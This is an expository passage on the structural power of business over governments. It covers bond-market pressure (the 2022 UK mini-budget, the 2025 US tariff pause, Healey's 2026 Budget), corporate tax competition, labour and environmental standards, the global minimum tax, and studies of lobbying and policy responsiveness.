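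A fast rise in yields can force a government to make a decision within days, rather than wait months for the next Budget, because many investors buy bonds with borrowed money. Take a 30-year bond that costs 100 and pays 4 a year. If yields go from 4% to 5%, its price falls to about 85. A fund that bought it with 40 of its own money and 60 of borrowed money now has only 25 of its own left, and its lender may demand more security that afternoon. The fund sells bonds to raise the cash, which lowers the price further and puts other funds in the same position.

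### What bond investors watch

In the mid-1990s Layna Mosley, then a doctoral student in political science at Duke University, read several works suggesting that investors in financial markets disliked left-wing governments. She wondered whether anyone had evidence for this. In 1997 she wrote to professional investors and spent six months interviewing those who replied, mostly in London and Frankfurt. She returned for more interviews in the autumn of 1998, after the Asian financial crisis.

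In *Room to Move*, Mosley (2000) combined these interviews with a statistical analysis of interest rates in rich democracies. She found that the pressure from bond markets was strong but narrow. Investors demanded higher yields from governments with high inflation or large deficits. They cared much less about how governments divided their spending, whom they taxed or which party was in office.

She argued that investors in rich countries hardly worried about default. They mainly feared that inflation would erode the value of their money, and they could learn most of what they needed to know from a few broad figures. Studying the labour laws of twenty countries would have taken a lot of time and rarely changed what they were willing to pay. In poorer countries default was a real danger, so investors also looked at what the government spent money on, how it regulated the economy and who might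 win the next election.

If Mosley is right, a government in a rich country could raise taxes on companies and spend all the money on pensions with little reaction from its lenders, because the deficit would stay the same.

Interviews are limited as evidence because fund managers may not know or admit how much politics affects them. In *Reflections*, Mosley (2019) recalls taking notes instead of recording the conversations, and says she should have reported more about who refused to meet her. But the statistical results agreed with the interviews, which makes it less likely that the investors were misleading her.

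Later research mostly supports her on partisanship and microeconomic policy. Mosley, Paniagua and Wibbels (2020) argue in *Moving markets?* that reforms to labour markets, company taxes and product standards have few systematic effects on government bonds. Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019) report in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?* that left-wing victories do not systematically raise borrowing costs, even in developing countries. Brazil's bonds fell sharply before Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidency in 2002, but people remember that election better than the many that did not affect bond prices.

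But the short list of things investors watch can change. In *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, Barta, Baccaro and Johnston studied 23 rich countries from 1980 to 2017. They found that belonging to a monetary union such as the euro was an advantage while investors mainly feared inflation, but became a disadvantage in the late 2000s, when investors began to fear default, because members had fewer ways to respond to a crisis.

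Investors may also look more closely at deficits than Mosley thought. Peppel-Srebrny (2020) compared 31 advanced economies from 1990 onwards and found that markets charged governments significantly more for deficits that funded current spending than for those that funded public investment. A deficit due only to more investment would have lowered yields. By contrast, Emma Moriarty, a bond fund manager, told Reuters that the purpose of borrowing matters less than the volume, and that on Budget day the market reacts to the number of bonds it will have to buy. Both may be right, since a large issue of new bonds can depress prices for a few weeks even if it funds a railway that later makes the country richer and its debt safer.

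### Credit ratings

Three US-based agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, grade governments from AAA downwards on how likely they are to repay their debts. The agencies don't lend money, but their grades matter because many investors use them to decide what to buy, and some funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade.

Zsófia Barta and Alison Johnston found more partisanship in ratings than Mosley had found among investors. Their 2018 article *Rating Politics?* covers 23 rich countries from 1995 to 2014. After controlling for economic conditions, they found that negative rating changes, including downgrades, were more likely under left-wing leaders and after voters removed a non-left government. An agency could answer that it has to forecast policy years ahead and that a new government's promises are relevant to the forecast. To show bias, a researcher would need to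 know whether left-wing governments later repaid as reliably as the grades given to other governments implied. Rich countries default so rarely that there is little data on this.

Event studies estimate the effect of a rating change itself by comparing yields just before and just after the announcement, assuming that little else changed in between. In 2012, António Afonso, Davide Furceri and Pedro Gomes used daily data for European Union countries and found that yields responded significantly, mainly to bad news. But over one or two weeks the influence ran in both directions, because agencies also downgraded countries whose yields had already risen. Some of the apparent effect of a downgrade is therefore due to the problems that prompted it.

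In August 2011 Standard & Poor's took away the United States' AAA rating, and American yields fell on the next trading day because frightened investors still thought American government bonds were the safest asset available. Britain has lost its AAA rating too. The IMF found that advanced economies with lower ratings tend to pay a larger premium for long-term borrowing, but investors can read the same debt figures as the agencies and might charge this premium even without the ratings. Ratings probably give investors the most leverage over governments that, unlike Britain and the United States, are close to losing the grade many funds require.

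### The British mini-budget of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new Conservative government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. They included abolishing the top rate of income tax and cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax from 19% to 25%. He did not say how he would pay for the cuts or publish an official forecast. The government had also just promised an expensive subsidy for energy bills. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from under 4% to about 5% within days.

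Pension funds made the rise in gilt yields much worse. Many British funds had promised their members fixed pensions decades ahead. The lower yields are, the more money a fund needs today to meet such promises, so funds bought long-dated gilts, which gain value when yields fall. This is called liability-driven investment. Many funds borrowed to do this, which left them more money to invest in shares.

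When yields jumped, the pension funds' promises also became cheaper to meet, so most were not in long-term trouble. But their lenders wanted more collateral immediately. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, and since they were the main buyers of long-dated gilts, they had few others to sell to. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of these gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank spent only £19.3 billion. Its researchers later estimated that the forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

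The government reversed most of its tax cuts in stages. It restored the top rate of income tax on 3 October. On 14 October, the day the Bank's purchases ended, Truss dismissed Kwarteng and reinstated the rise in corporation tax. Three days later, the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, after 44 days in office.

The market reaction to Truss's tax cuts is unusually clear evidence of structural power. It came within hours of the announcement, and no bond investor had to lobby anyone. The IMF also found that risks specific to Britain, not global ones, accounted for most of the sharp rise in the premium on long-term gilts. But investors' opinion of the tax cuts explains only part of the rise in yields. If pension funds had borrowed less, yields might have risen less and the government might have retreated more slowly.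 The Bank of England also added to the pressure by refusing to extend its gilt purchases beyond 14 October. Banks withdrew hundreds of mortgage offers and Labour took a huge lead in the polls, which gave many Conservative MPs another reason to turn against Truss.

### The American tariff pause of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Share prices fell steeply. Investors who sell shares in a panic usually buy American government bonds, and at first they did, so yields fell. Then they began selling the bonds too, and the ten-year yield rose from below 4% to around 4.5% by 9 April. That day Trump suspended the higher tariffs on most countries for 90 days, though he kept a general tariff of 10% and raised the tariff on Chinese goods.

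*Prolonged Volatility and Bond Markets* (2025), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, attributes that spring's swings in American bond yields to Trump's erratic trade policy. When Trump paused many of his tariffs, he told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "yippy". Leaders rarely cite the bond market as a reason for retreating. The admission was awkward for Trump, which makes it more believable, although his treasury secretary said that the pause had been the strategy all along.

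Business people were also applying ordinary political pressure. On the morning of the pause, Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, went on a television programme that Trump was known to watch and said a recession was likely. The fall in share prices would have worried Trump too. Some of the bond selling came from hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money and, like the British pension funds, had to reduce their debts. The bond market probably affected the timing of the pause more than anything else, but Trump had other reasons to retreat.

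### Andy Burnham and the gilt market

In September 2025 Andy Burnham, then the Labour mayor of Greater Manchester, complained that Britain was "in hock to the bond market" (Ma, 2026, *The U.K. is getting a new prime minister*). He became prime minister ten months later.

The asset manager DPAM, in *The gilt market under pressure*, predicted that a Burnham victory would probably cause gilt prices to fall further. In May 2026 the ten-year gilt yield touched 5.1%, its highest since 2008. Goldman Sachs' *Why UK Gilt Yields Are Climbing* (2026) linked the rise to doubts about who would lead Britain and how much the next government would borrow. ING's *Rates Spark* (2026) argued that politics was getting too much of the blame, since oil prices had risen with the war in the Middle East and American yields were affecting British ones.

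Shortly before taking office in July, Burnham promised to keep the existing fiscal rules. Bruce reported that gilt investors showed little sign of concern, partly because of this promise and partly because oil prices were falling.

His chancellor, John Healey, still faced warnings from investors in September that the bond market would react badly if he reduced his margin against the fiscal rules (Lyon, 2026, *Healey plan to slash headroom would 'not be received well'*). The day before the Budget, the government sold nearly £5 billion of five-year gilts at the highest interest rate since 2008 (Lyon, 2026, *Government issues debt at post-crisis high on eve of Budget*).

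In the Budget of 28 October, Healey offered help with the cost of living, especially energy bills, and paid for it with taxes on banks, savers and landlords. He avoided broad tax rises and postponed large decisions on defence and welfare. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that debt interest will average £14 billion a year more than the official spring forecast, mainly because of the war. To absorb this cost, Healey reduced his margin from £24 billion to £15 billion.

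The predicted sell-off did not happen. The ten-year yield fell by 0.02 percentage points that day and the 30-year yield by 0.06 (Norman, 2026, *Healey avoids bond market backlash with ‘placeholder Budget’*). Deutsche Bank estimated that by 10 November the ten-year yield had fallen by almost 0.25 points, more than American and German yields. Investment Week ran a fund manager's comment, *M&G Investments’ Andrew Chorlton* (2026), under a headline saying that the Budget had given the bond market what it wanted.

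Burnham seems to have anticipated investors' reaction. He openly resented their influence, but promised to keep the rules they cared about before he had the power to break them. But he had other reasons for caution, because Labour's 2024 manifesto had ruled out higher taxes on working people and voters remembered mortgage rates rising under Truss. He may also be waiting for April 2027. Bruce pointed out that the target year then moves to 2030–31, after the next election, which would let Burnham spend more and promise cuts later.

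The calm market is inconclusive, because a cautious Budget would also produce calm. The best evidence would be Treasury papers showing that Healey dropped a more ambitious Budget after officials forecast its effect on yields.

### How much of a yield movement is about policy

The IMF's 2026 paper isolated the changes in yields that were common to the G7 countries and found that they explained between 60% and 90% of the variation in British yields between 2020 and 2026, depending on the period. Politicians and journalists nevertheless often treat a rise in yields as a judgement on the government.

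These percentages make the British part sound smaller than it is because they are shares of variance, which is based on the squares of the movements. If gilt yields typically move by 0.08 points a day and global factors explain 75% of the variance, the British part of a typical movement is 0.04 points, or half the size of the whole, since the square root of 25% is 50%. At the ends of the IMF's range, it would be about 0.05 or 0.025 points. By this standard, the fall of 0.02 points on the day of Healey's Budget was too small to mean much.

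The range also doesn't show how much the global share varied between years. The share dropped after the mini-budget, especially for 30-year gilts, rose again through 2024 and fell in 2025. An average for the whole period is therefore a poor guide to any particular week, and British causes dominated in some weeks, including in September 2022.

Some of the British causes of higher rates also lie outside government policy. Pension funds are buying fewer gilts because fewer employers now promise a fixed pension. The Resolution Foundation (2025), a British think tank, considers this a likely reason for the rise in long-term borrowing costs. Britain's official forecaster estimates that the decline in pension funds' holdings could eventually add about 0.8 percentage points to the interest rate on government debt. By comparison, the IMF found that since the mini-budget, a typical monthly rise in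 uncertainty about British policy has been associated with an increase of about 0.05 percentage points in the premium on ten-year gilts. The Bank of England's *What were the drivers of UK long-term interest rates in 2025?* also describes a worldwide rise that supply and demand in the gilt market amplified.

The global component may include some policy effects, though. If oil prices rise and yields go up everywhere, the IMF's method counts the shared movement as global, even if investors are partly reacting to how every government plans to pay for energy subsidies. A simple way to check a single event is to compare British yields with American and German ones over the same days, as Deutsche Bank did after the Budget. That comparison suggests investors were relieved, but it covers less than two weeks, and other British news in that time could also have affected gilts.

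Most yield movements are therefore a poor guide to what investors think of a government, but they still limit what it can do. Healey had to budget for £14 billion a year in extra interest, although the war that caused most of it had nothing to do with his policies. In such a case, investors leave a government with less to spend without objecting to anything it has done, and a chancellor cannot recover the money by pleasing them.

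### When lenders and companies disagree

Truss and Trump were both right-wing politicians, and the bond market checked her tax cuts and his tariffs. Investors who lend to governments want low inflation and reliable repayment, and parties of the left or right can threaten these.

Companies and bondholders often want different things. Kwarteng's plan would have kept corporation tax at 19%, but bondholders' reaction helped push it up to 25%. Healey taxed banks, and gilt prices rose. The two groups mostly agreed about tariffs, since many companies feared higher costs and bondholders feared inflation and disorder. Block's concept of "business confidence" combines the two groups. This works for a crisis like Chile's, where everyone with money was frightened, but not for an ordinary tax on profits.

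Such a tax might even please a government's lenders, because the revenue would reduce the deficit. The yield on the government's bonds might then fall. But if companies responded by investing elsewhere, the revenue would shrink and lenders would start to worry. The finance minister's choice therefore still depends on how many companies would leave.

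## Cross-country statistics on taxes and standards

How many companies would leave a country depends partly on how much other countries tax them. If governments cut taxes or standards one after another to attract or keep mobile capital, the result is called a race to the bottom. Statistics covering many countries and decades can show how far taxes fell and whether they fell together, but explaining why they fell is harder.

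### A model of tax competition

The standard model comes from Zodrow and Mieszkowski's *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (1986). In it, many identical local governments pay for public services by taxing capital. Capital can move freely between jurisdictions, but land and residents cannot.

In a hypothetical small country with k units of capital, one more unit yields 12 − k a year, so capital becomes less productive as more of it arrives. Investors can earn 5 abroad. Without a tax, they invest until the yield falls to 5, which happens at 7 units. After paying the investors, residents have 24.5 a year from their land and labour.

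The government then taxes each unit of capital at 2. Investors now need a yield of 7 to keep 5, so only 5 units stay. Residents' income falls to 12.5 and the government collects 10, for a total of 22.5. The country is worse off by 2, while investors lose nothing because they still earn 5 on every unit, at home or abroad.

The result changes if two such countries share a fixed 14 units and both levy the tax. Investors can no longer avoid it by moving capital, so each country keeps 7 units. Residents of each country still get 24.5 and each government collects 14, so investors pay the whole tax.

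| Situation | Capital in each country | Residents' income | Tax revenue | Investors' return per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 7 | 24.5 | 0 | 5 |
| One small country taxes at 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Both countries tax at 2 | 7 | 24.5 | 14 | 3 |

If foreigners own the capital, the residents gain 14. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, the residents own the capital, so they are only moving 14 of their own money into public services. They still benefit when governments act together, because a government acting alone costs its residents 12 for every 10 it raises and therefore spends too little on services they want.

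Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition* explains that a government acting alone overlooks the revenue other countries gain when the capital it drives out moves to them. If the 2 units that left went to a country with the same tax, that country would collect another 4 in revenue.

Every government in the model keeps its tax low because it expects a higher tax to drive capital away. Since the governments are identical and set the same tax, no capital moves. A researcher looking for capital flight would find none, even though the expectation of it had shaped every budget.

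If governments in the model could raise enough money from a fixed charge on each resident, they would not tax capital at all. Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, point out that in practice these taxes have not fallen to zero. One reason is that some profits depend on a firm's location, such as a city with many specialised suppliers, and a government can tax those profits without losing the firm. Large countries are also less likely than small ones to lose capital, because investors cannot easily find somewhere else to put so much of it.

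### Lower rates and higher revenue

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours lower business taxes, tracks the tax rates that countries set in law. In its data, the average rate on company profits fell from 40.18% in 1980 to 23.58% in 2025. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) covers a different set of countries and puts the average at 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2026. The long fall has therefore stopped, at least for now. In 2025, eight countries raised their rates and five cut them.

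Although tax rates fell, company taxes rose from an average of 2.5% of GDP in 2000 to 3.5% in 2023 across 135 countries and territories, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*. At a rate of 28%, revenue of 2.5% of GDP implies taxable profits of about 9% of GDP, while at 21.2%, revenue of 3.5% implies about 16.5%. This calculation is rough because the averages cover different countries, but taxable profits must have grown a great deal relative to GDP.

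Part of the growth came from governments broadening the tax base by allowing fewer deductions. Britain cut its rate from 52% to 35% between 1984 and 1986 while phasing out the full immediate deduction for machinery. Such a reform can leave total revenue unchanged while lowering taxes for the firms most likely to leave. At a 40% rate, a firm that earns 100 and deducts 40 pays 24. If the government cuts the rate to 30% and halves the deduction, the firm still pays 24, but a more profitable firm that earns 300 with the same deductions pays 84 instead of 104. Devereux and Loretz report that multinational companies may be more profitable and more mobile than other firms, so governments could have used such reforms to keep them.

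Profits may also have grown as a share of the economy. Devereux and Loretz think this highly plausible, since open borders let companies produce where costs are lower. If so, openness gave governments both a reason to cut the tax rate and more profit to tax.

Profit shifting, in which a company moves taxable profits abroad on paper, can reduce total tax revenue while raising the average share of GDP that countries collect. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country might own a brand and charge its sister companies for using it. If a profit of 10 moves from a country with a GDP of 1,000 and a 30% tax to one with a GDP of 50 and a 10% tax, the large country loses 3 in revenue, or 0.3% of its GDP, and the small one gains 1, or 2% of its GDP. The OECD cautions, however, that most differences between countries' revenue shares have other causes. In a working paper for the IMF, Crivelli, De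 Mooij and Keen found that the effect of other countries' taxes on a country's own tax base was if anything a greater concern for developing countries than for rich ones.

Steady tax revenue is poor evidence that investors lack structural power, because a government may have cut taxes for companies that could leave and made up the money from companies that could not.

### How strongly investment responds

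Countries can compete for investment by cutting taxes only if investment responds to taxes. In 2011 the economists Lars Feld and Jost Heckemeyer reviewed 45 studies of foreign direct investment, investment that gives a company control of a business abroad. In the median estimate, a tax rate one percentage point higher went with about 2.5% less such investment.

A government could often bear this loss. If a country raises its rate from 25% to 26%, it collects 4% more on each unit of profit. If foreign companies' taxable profits there fall by 2.5%, revenue from those companies still rises by about 1.4%. The finance minister might drop the increase anyway, because voters notice a cancelled factory more than a small gain in revenue.

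Effects on the whole economy are harder to find. In 2022 Sebastian Gechert and Philipp Heimberger combined 441 estimates from 42 studies of how corporate taxes affect economic growth. After correcting for the tendency to publish striking results, they could not rule out that cutting these taxes had no effect on growth. Ministers who expect a tax rise to cause a general slump may therefore overestimate the danger.

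### Testing whether dependence lowers taxes

Swank (1992) found that weak business investment went with lower corporate tax burdens. This pattern would follow from Lindblom's argument if governments make concessions to revive investment. But tax burdens calculated from revenue can also fall without any change in the law, because companies that lose money in a slump pay little tax.

Devereux and Loretz raise a similar problem with studies from the 1990s, including later work by Swank, that tested whether countries with more open economies taxed capital less. Most of these studies used revenue to measure taxes and found a weak relationship, or even higher taxes in open economies. Studies that used the rates and deductions written into law more often found lower taxes in open economies. Lucas Bretschger and Frank Hettich tried both measures in 2005 and got opposite results. Since openness can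 raise profits, and therefore tax revenue, the measures based on law are better evidence of what governments decided.

Hochgatterer and Leibrecht (2009), in *Tax competition as a cause of falling corporate income taxes*, put the results of tax competition studies on a common scale. In the simpler models of statutory tax rates, a rise in trade or foreign investment equal to one percentage point of GDP was associated with a tax rate about 0.6% lower, by the median estimate. A ten-point rise would therefore go with a rate of about 28% instead of 30%.

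Studies using companies' own accounts also found evidence against a race to the bottom. Firms tended to pay higher taxes in countries where foreigners owned more of the company assets. Governments may like taxing foreign owners because these owners cannot vote and cannot easily move a plant once they have built it.

### Do governments copy one another's rates?

A more direct test is whether a government cuts its tax rate when others cut theirs. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and distinguished two kinds of competition. Governments compete for paper profits through the rate set by law, because a company that shifts profits cares about the tax on each extra unit of profit it reports. They compete for capital through the effective marginal rate, which accounts for deductions and measures how much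 tax discourages a project that is barely worth doing.

Devereux and colleagues found both kinds, with stronger evidence for the rate set by law. When the average rate in other countries fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by around 0.7 points. Governments responded to each other only if their economies had no significant capital controls. In the paper's model, the removal of these controls explains almost all of the predicted fall in rates.

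This supports the usual reply to Vogel, that structural power grew because capital became easier to move. But rates could have fallen together for at least three other reasons.

Governments may have adopted the same ideas. In the 1980s many economists recommended lower tax rates and fewer deductions, and a finance minister who agreed might have cut the rate even if no company could leave. Governments may also have faced the same shock, such as a world recession. Voters may also have compared their taxes with those in neighbouring countries and punished governments that charged more, which economists call yardstick competition. An earlier version of *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano 2002) calls this last explanation unlikely because corporate tax is complicated and few voters think about it.

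Shared ideas are harder to rule out as an explanation for why countries' tax rates moved together. Hochgatterer and Leibrecht point out that in the 2008 paper's preferred tests, countries followed one another only when the researchers gave every other country equal weight. The average rate of the other 20 countries is then nearly the same for France as for Italy, so the statistics can hardly distinguish whether France was following the others or moving with a trend common to all of them that year.

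Devereux and colleagues answer that shared ideas should also have affected countries with capital controls, where they found no such pattern. This is a good argument, but the same ideas may have led governments to remove the controls. Margaret Thatcher's government, which believed in freer markets throughout, abolished Britain's currency controls in 1979 and began cutting corporation tax in 1984.

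Comparing countries by location gives better evidence of whether governments cut taxes to stop businesses from moving. Hochgatterer and Leibrecht describe a study by Karen Crabbé and Hylke Vandenbussche of 15 members of the European Union from 1993 to 2006. Members that bordered the low-tax countries joining from the east responded more strongly to tax cuts there than members further away did. A factory could move to Slovakia more easily from Austria than from Portugal, although tax experts in both countries could read about Slovakia's reforms equally easily. This evidence isn't conclusive, since neighbours also share economic shocks and their voters may compare taxes.

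The halt in the decline of tax rates since 2020 also counts against a race to zero, which would not have stopped at about 21%. Rates may have finished a slow adjustment to the removal of capital controls, or governments may have needed the money after the pandemic.

### Labour and environmental standards

Labour standards are harder to compare than tax rates because a country can keep a strict law and stop enforcing it. In 2013 Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati compared labour standards in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. They found that countries tended to have weaker standards when standards in other countries were weaker. The link was clearer for enforcement than for laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. A government that fears losing factories may therefore send out fewer inspectors rather than repeal a popular law.

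Trade can also push standards up. In a 2009 study of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash found that countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for workers tended to have stronger labour laws themselves. The standards of a country's customers mattered, not how much it traded. But the effect was weaker for practice than for the law, so some governments may have passed laws mainly to satisfy foreign buyers.

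American states enforce many federal pollution laws, so they can compete for investment by enforcing them leniently. In 2007 David Konisky examined state enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. He found that states responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. But he did not find that they responded mainly when a rival became more lenient, as they would in a race to the bottom.

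In a 1995 book, Vogel described a race upward that he called the "California effect". California's air was so bad that federal law let it set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they designed cleaner cars. Other states could then adopt the same limits at little extra cost. Foreign manufacturers that already met the Californian standard also had less reason to oppose strict rules at home. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide because making separate products would cost more.

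A government with a large market can regulate products with much less fear of companies leaving than when it regulates production. If California had limited the smoke from car factories, a company could have built its factory in Nevada and gone on selling to Californians. A limit on the exhaust of cars sold in California applies wherever the factory is, so a company can avoid it only by giving up its Californian customers. A small country has less of this advantage, because a company might stop selling there.

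### The truce over Kansas City

Greater Kansas City lies across the border between Kansas and Missouri. From 2009 to 2019, each state paid companies to move over from the other, often only a few miles. According to Kim (2023), in *Interjurisdictional Competition and Coordination*, Kansas spent $199 million and attracted 7,449 jobs, while Missouri spent $212 million and attracted 6,565. Together they spent $411 million to move a net 884 jobs into Kansas, and the metropolitan area as a whole gained almost nothing.

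Few of these companies seemed likely to leave the area altogether, though the restaurant chain Applebee's crossed the state line twice and then left for California in 2015. Many residents commuted across the border, so each state benefited from jobs on the other side. Kim argues that the states should therefore have offered little, and that they offered so much because governors wanted credit for winning companies. An earlier paper, *Economic Spillovers and Political Payoffs in Government Competition for Firms* (Kim, 2021), estimated that such political gains accounted for at least 20% of what Missouri paid to firms with more than 50 jobs. A company can thus have leverage over a governor even when its move would do the state little harm.

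Missouri offered a truce in 2014, but Kansas turned it down. Its Republican governor, Sam Brownback, had cut taxes sharply and cited companies' moves from Missouri as proof that the cuts worked. Kansas officials also said that companies might leave the area if neither state could pay them to stay. A Missouri senator thought the chance of this "exceedingly slim". In 2016 Brownback proposed a truce with an exception for companies that invested at least $10 million in a new building, and Missouri refused.

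In 2019, after Kansas had abandoned Brownback's tax policy and elected a Democrat, Laura Kelly, the two states agreed to stop paying companies to move across the state line between the border counties unless the companies created new jobs. Local business leaders had been asking for this since 2011, though some of their own members stood to receive the payments.

The truce was soon under strain. Missouri offered the financial firm Waddell & Reed $62 million in state incentives to move from Kansas, arguing that the deal predated the agreement. In 2020 Kansas made a $20 million offer to a construction company on similar grounds. In December 2025 the Kansas City Chiefs, the area's American football team, announced a move from Missouri to a new stadium in Kansas, which Kansas will help pay for through a separate programme. In the model, two governments that share a fixed amount of capital do best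 by taxing it together. But each can gain from breaking the agreement, especially when the prize is as large as the Chiefs.

### The global minimum tax

In 1992 a committee advising the European Community proposed a minimum corporate tax rate of 30%. At the time, every rate in Europe was higher except a special Irish rate for manufacturers. Ten years later, a third of European Union members had rates of 30% or less, according to a 2002 paper by Devereux and colleagues. In 2021 more than 140 countries agreed on a global minimum of 15%.

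The minimum applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another 10. The country where it earned the profit can collect this first. If that country doesn't, the group's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

A low-tax country therefore gains little by refusing to collect the top-up tax, because the company will probably pay it to another country instead. The American government used the same method in 1935, when it taxed employers whether or not their state had unemployment insurance. The method seems to have worked again. According to the Tax Foundation, nine of the 18 countries with rates below 15% had introduced the top-up tax by 2025, as had six of the 15 places with no general corporate tax, including Bermuda and the Bahamas.

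The 15% global minimum tax has little effect on average rates, since most countries already charged more. Governments can also compete in other ways, because the rules exempt part of the profit from real factories and staff and treat some cash tax credits more leniently than ordinary tax cuts. The Tax Foundation reports that countries are considering such credits to attract multinationals. So the minimum may do more to stop competition for profits shifted on paper than competition for factories, although finance ministers are usually more afraid of losing factories.

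The United States never adopted the rules. On taking office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then considered raising taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it saw as unfair to American companies. In June the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from top-up taxes collected outside the country where they earned the profit, and Congress dropped the threatened tax increase. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026.

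American companies still pay a top-up tax in countries that charge one on profits earned there, and the United States has its own minimum tax on their foreign income. But a low-tax country that mainly hosts American companies now has less reason to keep its top-up tax, because other countries can no longer collect the money if it doesn't. European companies have a new reason to ask for the same treatment.

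American companies got this exemption without having to threaten to leave any country. The US government threatened to tax foreign investors, and other governments gave way because their own companies depended on the American market.

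## Statistical studies and interviews on lobbying

A government may cut taxes on companies because it fears losing them or because it listened to their lobbyists, and tax rates alone cannot show which. But there are records of lobbying, especially in the United States, where a 1995 law requires companies to report what they spend on it. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of business's success lobbying explains. Some writers attribute the rest to structural power, although the rest also includes the effects of public opinion, politicians' own convictions and luck.

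### Whose preferences policy follows

The best-known study of who gets their way in American politics is a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a possible change in government policy. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded where 43 prominent interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

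Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none. In *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, a 2019 essay in the journal American Affairs, Woll reports that elites had almost twice the effect of business groups, which in turn had twice the effect of mass-membership groups.

The "elites" in this study were people at the 90th percentile of income, who are comfortable but seldom rich. Enns points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) that a family at that level earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the people who decide where to build factories.

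The affluent also usually agree with everyone else. Across the 1,779 questions, support at the 90th income percentile had a correlation of 0.94 with support at the median. Bashir (2015) criticised the claim that average citizens have virtually no influence, partly for this reason. When two groups nearly always want the same things, small errors in measuring their opinions can determine which group appears influential in a statistical model.

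Gilens had tried to get around this by looking only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. On these, the chance of adoption rose with support among the affluent but not with support among the poor. Enns argues that this method can hide the influence of the poor, because proposals that the affluent liked better than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support. The effect is easier to see with 80 imaginary proposals:

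| Support among the poor | Passed, where the affluent were keener | Passed, where the affluent were less keen | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 14 of 40 |
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 14 of 40 |

Greater support among the poor raises the pass rate by ten points in both middle columns, from 40% to 50% and from 20% to 30%. But most proposals with little support among the poor have more support among the affluent, and these pass more often anyway. The two effects cancel out in the total, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

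Enns tested Gilens's method on 1,000 simulated datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, set at 0.164 each. The method estimated the influence of the poor at about zero and that of the affluent at 0.49, almost exactly matching its results from the real data. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, the estimates for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.31.

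This doesn't show that politicians listen to the poor. When Enns simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, a similar correction still gave them an influence of 0.31, because they agree with the affluent so often. Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy follows. The data can distinguish the influence of the public as a whole from that of interest groups, and policy seems to follow both. The estimate was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

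In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), a published exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this changes the political conclusion much. He found it hard to imagine that influence does not rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed, but said nobody should draw conclusions about the super-rich from a study of the 90th percentile.

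The paradox arises because proposals that appeal more to the affluent than to the poor pass more often, even when total support among the affluent is the same. This is the most interesting result for structural power. Enns cites the political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that proposals favoured by poorer people face a harder political environment. Fear of losing investment could be part of that environment. A minister who drops a tax on profits because of this fear may disappoint the poor more than the affluent without comparing their opinions. But lobbying or politicians' own beliefs could produce the same pattern.

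The pattern also does not always benefit the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The pattern made this cut more likely, although most of the affluent opposed it.

*Rich have a slight edge* finds a modest advantage for the rich across about 3,000 proposals in thirty countries over almost forty years. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, a research summary from Oxford, finds strikingly similar patterns in the United States and Europe. European campaigns cost less and rely more on public money, so American campaign donations are unlikely to be the main cause. But several of the European studies followed Gilens's method and may share its flaw.

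None of this research covers nondecisions. Pollsters ask about proposals that someone has already raised in public, so a tax that a finance minister quietly abandoned would not be among the 1,779 proposals.

### When business unites

The United States Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, takes positions on bills that affect companies in many industries. Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, used these positions to find issues on which business was united, then looked at what Congress did. Business tended to lose unless the public supported its position. Smith argues that this is because the issues that unite companies, such as tax rates and air pollution, also attract the most media coverage, so voters learn where their representatives stand and the representatives take more care to please them.

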